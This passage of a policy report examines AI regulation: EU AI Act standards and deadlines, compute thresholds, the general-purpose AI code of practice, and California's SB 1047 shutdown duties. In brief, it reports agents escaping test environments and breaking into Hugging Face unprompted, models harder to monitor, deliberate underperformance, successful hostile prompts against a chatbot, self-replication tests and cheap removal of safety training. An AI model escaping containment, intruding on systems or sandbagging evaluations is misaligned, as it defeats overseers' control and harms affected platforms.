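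Reviewing a sample is more realistic, but the right size depends on its purpose. Paul and Nandy judged 50 answers far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence, 59 randomly chosen answers are enough to find at least one bad answer when 5 per cent of all answers are bad, and 50 are nearly enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points takes up to 385. Article 14 does not specify which of these aims a provider should pursue, or whether sampling counts as effective oversight.

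Paul and Nandy argue that the Act's technical duties suit systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, better than systems that write text. One chatbot looked up answers in 84,000 documents, which its owners replaced every week. After three updates, the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model had not changed. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data, and a document library that a system consults while running is, strictly speaking, none of these. The Commission wrote its proposal before such chatbots were common, but the legislators had more than a year to deal with this after the chatbots became popular.

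### Who writes the technical standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, so that judges and companies do not have to work it out alone. A company that follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers. Companies may choose another method but must then show that it is good enough. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

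In June 2021, two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two bodies to write standards for high-risk systems. It asked before legislators had finished the Act, presumably to save time, so the committee had to work from a text that was still changing. When the final Act appeared, only nine months remained until the first deadline.

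JTC 21 includes people from industry, small businesses, universities and non-governmental organisations, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Consumer and trade union organisations also take part. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Practitioners therefore have far more control over these standards than they had over any of the rules in the earlier cases.

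That control has raised the opposite worry, regulatory capture. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the work, and it complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. When the group asked which organisations the experts worked for, the Commission said it held no documents with this information.

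In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not write the standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to list a finished standard in the Official Journal, but it considers itself unable to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

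This division of labour is a problem because some of the "technical" content involves value judgments. Engineers can estimate how many wrong labels a data set contains and what it would cost to halve the number, but technical expertise cannot settle how many mistakes are acceptable in a system that decides who receives welfare payments. If the legislators leave that question open and the Commission defers to the committee, the experts will decide it by default.

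### Missed deadlines and the Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission revised its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed on what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

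They also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the preceding public consultation went well. The committee would then address comments from the consultation only in the next version of the standard, so a practitioner might identify a fault in time and still see it published. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

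Companies were due to face duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 without standards showing how to meet them. The European Parliament and Council responded by amending the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. According to its recitals, the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

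The duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring and lending now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus mainly changed the timetable, but it also fixed some wording. Article 4 had required every company that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. It now requires companies to take measures to support that understanding, so the legislators again replaced a required result with a required effort. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old one could make a system high-risk without good reason.

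Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law normally protects from processing. The Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data for bias checks. The Omnibus also extends this exception to organisations that use those systems and to other AI providers and users, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards. In New York, by comparison, missing information on race and sex weakened most of the published audits.

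By late 2026 the committee had completed one standard for the Act. It deals with quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and checks its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard gained its legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The remaining standards were still in development that month, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records. (The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, which have a separate code of practice.)

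A provider has an official standard to follow for managing quality, but none devoted to data sets or human oversight. In November 2026, an inquiry by the European Ombudsman led to a request that the Commission make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The legislators knowingly left the details to others, as is normal in EU product law, so the delay does not show that they lacked expertise. Their mistake was to set a date for the duties that did not depend on the standards being ready. The committee had plenty of expertise and still needed more than three years to produce its first standard.

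### Do non-technical authors explain bad definitions of AI agents?

Critics often attribute faults in AI rules to their authors' lack of technical knowledge. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a preprint from March, make this argument about AI agents, systems in which a model takes several steps towards a goal and uses tools such as a browser. Osmond is at a law centre in London and Jego at an engineering school in Paris. They examined eleven texts and found four recurring errors:

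- The texts describe software in human terms, such as "reasoning" and "deciding".
- Some define agentic AI as several cooperating agents, although a single model with the right tools can act as an agent.
- Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego see it as a difference in design, between a model that answers once and a program that runs the model repeatedly and carries out its commands.
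- A few claim that agents "learn" and "remember", when the model stays fixed and the program merely adds stored text to its input.

They conclude that the Act's drafters worked without meaningful participation from computer scientists or AI engineers. They think regulators should focus on what developers control, such as which databases an agent may change.

The second criticism is convincing. One model that can transfer money may do more harm than ten that only exchange messages, so the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. The advice to examine an agent's permissions is also useful, because an inspector can check those permissions.

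The explanation is much weaker than the criticism. Osmond and Jego cite no drafting records showing who wrote the texts or whom the drafters consulted. One text comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which employs many scientists and engineers. Another is a bank's press release and a third is an academic paper, so neither is evidence of how governments draft rules.

Engineers also use the vocabulary that Osmond and Jego blame on non-engineers. Osmond and Jego acknowledge that AI developers describe their products as reasoning and deciding. Their proposed definition, assembled from developers' documentation, describes an agent as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" and "adapting its behaviour". If six leading developers talk this way, adding engineers to a drafting committee would not remove this vocabulary from the rules.

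They themselves note that several definitions date from before agents were common, which is a better explanation. Part of the problem would then be a change in technology rather than a drafting gap.

Some of Osmond and Jego's technical claims are also too strong. They say that the developer's instructions and permissions strictly limit what an agent can do. Permissions can do this if the surrounding software enforces them, but written instructions are much less reliable. When Paul and Nandy tested the financial chatbot with 200 hostile inputs, 8 per cent of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. Osmond and Jego also argue that an agent that draws on stored text "has not changed at all", so there may be no reason to assess it again. But the financial chatbot made up more than twice as many answers after its owners replaced its documents, and a regulator would want to know about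 that change.

It also makes sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. One purchasing agent might need approval for every payment, and another only for payments above €1,000. Both run in the same kind of loop, but the second can do more without approval, so a rule could reasonably treat them differently.

### Can a model copy itself?

Osmond and Jego criticize a warning about "self-replicating" models in the G7's 2023 code of conduct. They object that it treats models like biological viruses, although a model "cannot mechanically self-replicate" and can only write code that "might copy files" if a poorly secured environment runs it.

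The first half of the sentence is true in a narrow sense. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. A computer worm also does nothing until a machine runs it, yet engineers have called worms self-replicating for decades. The second half describes the case the G7 was worried about, since an agent is a model in an environment that runs its code.

Researchers can test whether agents have the skills to replicate themselves. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published a set of these tests called RepliBench. It broke replication down into component abilities, such as obtaining computing resources and copying a model to another machine, and measured them in controlled conditions. Models at the time succeeded at many of the components but failed at some of the hardest. The Institute concluded that they did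 not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but that their abilities were improving quickly.

These results show that government specialists consider the question meaningful and think measurement can answer it. The results do not show that a model has ever escaped and spread. An engineer who removed the warning from the G7 code because models are "only" text generators would have made the code less accurate.

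### When technical writers misread the law

Osmond and Jego also make legal mistakes. They argue that the AI Act has no clear way to assign responsibility when a company takes another firm's model, adds tools and gives it access to a customer database. At one point they describe the "provider" as the creator of the underlying model. The Act defines a system's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model can therefore be the provider of that agent. Article 25 also sets out when a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

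The rules may still be hard to apply to a particular agent. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which appeared after the preprint, do clarify that linked systems count as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

Paul and Nandy identify a more common misreading, which they admit making in an earlier version of their paper. Article 11 requires only a general description of a model's training data, but technical writers have criticised the Act for requiring companies to document every item, which would be unworkable for a model trained on trillions of words. The company that makes a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training data. A business that builds on the model can largely rely on that summary and has to document only the data it controls, such as the examples it used to adapt the model.

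The critics were thus wrong that the legislators had imposed an impossible duty. A company that believed them might spend months demanding records that its supplier did not have to keep, or give up on a product it could lawfully sell.

Paul and Nandy propose to turn the Act's vague duties into 43 automatic checks. Where the text gives no number, the provider declares one and records its reasons. For resistance to attacks, under Article 15, they suggest this formula:

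required pass rate = the higher of (a minimum for the field) and (the provider's claimed rate − the drop it declares tolerable)

Suppose a provider claims that its system withstands 95 per cent of test attacks, and the provider tolerates a drop of three percentage points. If the minimum for the field is 90 per cent, the system must withstand 92 per cent, because this is above the minimum. The method makes the provider's choices visible, so an auditor can dispute them. But a provider that claims little and tolerates a large drop has to meet only the minimum, which somebody must still set. Paul and Nandy would take the minimum from published tests until official standards are available.

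Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems and found all twelve problems that experts had identified by hand. For the chatbot, the checks took 18 hours, compared with 72 by hand. Two systems are a small sample, and both the checks and the problems depend on Paul and Nandy's reading of the law, as they acknowledge. That reading was already out of date in one respect when they posted the paper in September 2026. The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties take effect, but the Omnibus had postponed them in July.

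## Computing-power thresholds and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act's duties on data quality and human oversight depend on what a system is for, such as hiring or lending. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and go into many products, so regulators can't judge it by a single use. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for such models. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added these rules after ChatGPT and similar products appeared, and decided which models needed the strictest ones based on how much computation was used to train them.

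The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model's capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The company that provides such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The Act states these duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice.

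### Why lawmakers counted operations

A regulator can test what a model can do only after a developer has trained it. Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is known earlier because the developer must reserve chips and money in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

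Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give further reasons for the choice. Outsiders can in principle check a model's training compute, and a high threshold spares small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also cites this concentrated supply chain as a reason compute has been a reasonable proxy for capability.

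*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures companies report about themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to verify them.

### Working out the number

For many language models, the Commission's guidelines accept this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

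At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The two models would probably behave much alike, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for the second.

The threshold is also applied to an estimate, which the Commission accepts if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Computation after the main training run counts too. If the developer of the smaller model spends another 1.5 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. A provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count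 the computation used to generate all 100.

A provider can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Based on the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 of them running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in just over 23 days.

American texts have set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used that number to decide which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's bills on frontier AI use it too. The same 10,000 chips would need almost eight months to reach it. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the EU threshold had immediate relevance, unlike the American one. The EU also attached heavier duties to its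 threshold, so wrongly placing a model above it burdens the developer more than the same mistake would have under the order.

### Where the proxy fails

The threshold stays fixed while the computing power used in training grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that this computing power doubles about every six months for leading models, which means a tenfold increase in about 20 months. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models will soon cover many ordinary ones. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

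The threshold also misses some capable models, because developers have learned to get more capability from each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. On DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

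In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. It had built R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. By DeepSeek's account, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics and programming. The Commission counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning towards the total, but a provider may need little of it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that such extra training can be extremely efficient and still improve performance significantly.

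The guidelines leave a gap for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then uses it to teach a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Under the guidelines, the company leaves out the large model's training, so the small model counts as about a quarter of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a training run that used five times the threshold. There may be a practical reason for this exclusion, since a company that learns from a competitor's model often can't know how much computation that model took.

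The thresholds also don't count anything that happens after training. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and picks the best result. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU Act, the revoked American order and British plans all ignore computation spent when people use a model. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 operations in training might require only 10^24 if enough computation is spent during use.

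Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thought this could break the whole approach, but he also noted that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more computation might not have been able to use most of it. Ord suggested keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from extra computation in use. Officials would then need to define that kind of training, and their definition could go out of date as quickly as the threshold has.

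Wang, Selbst and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026). Regulators like compute because it is easy to measure, but the harm a model does depends mostly on its use, which compute does not measure. The paper favors regulating particular uses and relying on technical proxies only sparingly. That approach works well for hiring or lending, but it would have helped less with the main AI incident of summer 2026, in which more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the software platform Hugging Face (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). OpenAI was still testing the agents, and no customer had yet used them.

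### A first filter that officials can revise

The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" in its guidelines. Defenders of this measure value it as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Ansari finds this view across much of the literature, including among critics who think the filter is inadequate on its own. The Act supports this view, since exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider can challenge.

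A provider whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold may argue that the model cannot match the most advanced ones. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the guidelines treat them as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. DeepSeek's models or a strong distilled model could therefore come under the stricter rules regardless of their compute. But companies only have to notify the Commission about models above the threshold, so officials must identify risky models below it themselves.

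Finally, the Commission can change the threshold, or add other measures to it, by a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act alone, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Lawmakers foresaw that the number would become outdated and provided an easy way to amend it, as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had done for their lists of chemicals.

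The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they recommended a threshold of 10^26. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and in September Ansari listed the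 threshold in force as 10^25.

It is reasonable to hesitate over raising the threshold to 10^26. The change would exempt many ordinary models from the stricter rules, but it would also miss more of the small, efficient ones. And if the largest training runs keep growing tenfold every 20 months, the new threshold would soon be as outdated as the old one.

The alternatives have problems too. In another study from the same collection, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring capability with a set of benchmarks, updated every six months, and taking precautions against companies that make their models underperform on purpose. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks for a capability test only as an option, because relying fully on benchmarks would give companies little legal certainty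 while they keep changing and becoming too easy. For now, it recommends using compute rather than the amount of training data, since data quality matters more than volume and companies have to track their compute anyway.

Lack of expertise explains little of this. Specialists have described the proxy's weaknesses in detail, and officials have repeated them in their own documents. The Commission changed a different number after experts and the public commented on it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that a consultation paper proposed 10^22 operations as the sign that a model counts as general-purpose at all. The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 because some of the models behind the earlier figure were research projects that the Act was never meant to cover.

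### How experts drafted the code

The code of practice lets companies show that they meet the Act's duties before official technical standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting but left the writing to thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern risk internally. Other chairs were lawyers or specialists in AI policy, so the drafting team combined technical and legal knowledge from the start.

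Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024, among them AI companies, other businesses, academics and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The November draft was an outline in places, with open questions for the participants. Later drafts added detail and then cut it back. The March draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final code has ten, plus one each on transparency and copyright. The transparency and copyright commitments apply to a much larger group of providers.

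An important change concerned the risks that every company with a systemic-risk model must assess. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination. In March the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
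- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The chairs could not settle this change with technical expertise alone, because whether discrimination belongs on a list of catastrophic risks depends partly on how one reads the Act and partly on which harms one thinks a safety team should spend its time on.

### From a general duty to named responsibilities

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify who inside the company should do it. Commitment 8 of the code addresses this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) summarises the commitment's three measures.

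A company must first assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a model did worryingly well at finding weaknesses in computer networks, for example, the head of research might own that risk and have to reduce it. A chief risk officer would support and monitor this work, internal auditors would check that the arrangements function, and a board committee would oversee everyone. The company must describe this division of responsibilities in the safety framework that the code requires.

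It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector can check most of this by asking for names, budgets and documents, but couldn't check the sentence in Article 55 that way. The third measure, to promote "a healthy risk culture", is almost as open-ended as the Act.

Even the more specific measures left companies unsure. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the Commission published the report on Commitment 8 because providers needed help interpreting it. The report found that the division of the four responsibilities most needed clarification, and it offered a detailed checklist. A company may now have to read the Act, the code, the report and the checklist to find out who should be responsible for a risk.

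The code is much more specific about reporting incidents. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

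### Who signed, who refused and who complained

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required.

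Kaplan's objection resembles W. Hays Parks's objection to the Red Cross guidance on civilians in war, which was that experts without a mandate had made new law and called it interpretation. This is less serious when a code is voluntary, since Meta could decline to sign it and still sell its models in Europe. But officials may come to treat the code's details as part of the law. In November 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliged companies to have outside experts test very capable models. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it does not require the testers to be outsiders. The requirement for independent evaluators comes from the code, which allows exceptions.

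Two civil society groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, complained that large AI developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs drafting the code, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The chairs had good reason to meet the developers, because only they knew in detail how their companies tested models and what a new requirement would cost. But the meetings also let developers argue for lighter requirements without critics there to respond. Publishing a full record of the workshops would have kept most of the benefit of consulting developers and made their influence easier to judge.

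The timetable also favoured large organisations. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which was manageable for a company with a policy department but hard for a small charity or start-up. Industry complained at least as much about the timing and burden of the rules as about access. A week before the final code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years.

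### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

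Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts.

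The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

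According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

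On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

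Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The code's reporting deadlines do not solve this problem, because a five-day limit that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company does not notice it. Requiring companies to keep and review logs of what agents do during tests would address the problem more directly than a shorter deadline.

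Uuk also describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell asked European leaders to enforce the rules fully. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on those reports. Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that enforcement always begins with requests for information, and that formal investigations could follow.

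## Shutdown and safety-plan duties in California and in Congress

The European Commission can restrict the sale of a dangerous AI model, but only the people running the model can shut it down. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to do so. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The early shutdown duty was badly worded, but Wiener corrected it before the final vote. Critics often blamed the bill's faults on politicians who did not understand AI, although AI researchers had helped to promote it.

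### What SB 1047 required

The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". It also had to protect the model against theft and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

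The broadest duty was to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a violation caused death or damage, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum first penalty would be $10 million.

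Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose such a risk. The bill specified that this did not mean certainty, but companies still feared that a court would treat it as a guarantee. In August 2024, after objections from Anthropic and others, Wiener changed the phrase to "reasonable care", which courts have applied in negligence cases for generations. He also dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

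In medicine, common practice gives such a duty its meaning, but AI safety had little common practice in 2024. Under the final bill, a court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies that made similarly powerful models. This comparison would have been less useful if the whole industry was careless.

### What a developer can switch off

To shut a model down, someone has to stop every program that runs its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A developer's power therefore depends on who controls the computers. It could proceed like this:

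1. It stops its own training run. Saved versions of the model stay on its disks until someone deletes them.
2. It stops the model on its own servers, so customers' requests fail. An AI agent on a customer's computer also stalls if it relies on those servers for each step, but ordinary programs that the agent has already started keep running.
3. It tells cloud companies that host the model under contract to stop. This works if the contract allows it and the companies cooperate.
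4. If it has published the weights, it removes them from its download page. This prevents new downloads from that page but does nothing to existing copies.

The developer can do no more than this, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can run it offline, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no list of who has one. The developer has no control over a stolen copy either.

The first version of the bill defined a full shutdown to include all copies of a model and all models derived from it, on any computer in "a person's" custody or control. It did not make clear whether that person was the developer. Programmers who worked with published models objected that no developer could meet this duty, and some feared that a company could delete the model they had built on. The final text limited a shutdown to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". As with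 the EU's demand for error-free data, practitioners pointed out an impossible duty early enough for legislators to change it.

The amendment did not settle who was responsible for altered copies. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over the risks from other people's versions, unless somebody had spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to adapt the model. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

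This problem had not yet arisen, because no published model was large enough to fall under the bill. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest published model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold.

### The researchers who disagreed

In California, an organisation that sponsors a bill typically helps write it and campaigns for it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. The third, Yann LeCun, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet.

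Hinton and Bengio argued that the next generation of models could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the bill was light regulation because it applied only to very expensive models and mostly required tests that leading companies had already promised to run. Developers could choose their own methods.

Ng thought the bill wrongly regulated a general technology instead of its uses. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot guarantee that customers will use it to build a blender or a dialysis machine and not a guided bomb. Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models. She also warned that a shutdown duty would discourage people from building on published models, which universities depend on. LeCun regarded the catastrophic risks as speculative and objected to regulating research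 and development at all.

The motor analogy has a weakness, because a motor contributes little to the design of a bomb, whereas a model may supply knowledge that the bomb's maker lacks. A developer can test for that before release but cannot test every later alteration, so Li's objection to liability is stronger than Ng's objection to testing. LeCun's objection has weakened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to.

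The bill's supporters and opponents both knew that developers cannot recall model weights once they publish them. Supporters concluded that developers should take more care before publishing, while opponents concluded that developers should not be held responsible for what other people do with the weights. Better technical knowledge could not settle this, because the two sides disagreed about who should bear a risk that nobody fully controls.

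Several of these experts also had interests in the outcome. LeCun worked for Meta, which published its models' weights, and Li had founded an AI company. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services and gave up his stake after critics pointed it out.

### The working group and SB 53

Newsom found the bill too stringent and one-size-fits-all, according to the press article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to advise the state. Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group.

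The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they publish. It also favoured incident reporting and protection for employees who report dangers. The group took no side on any particular bill.

Wiener was already working on a smaller bill, SB 53, and expanded it in July. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

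| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
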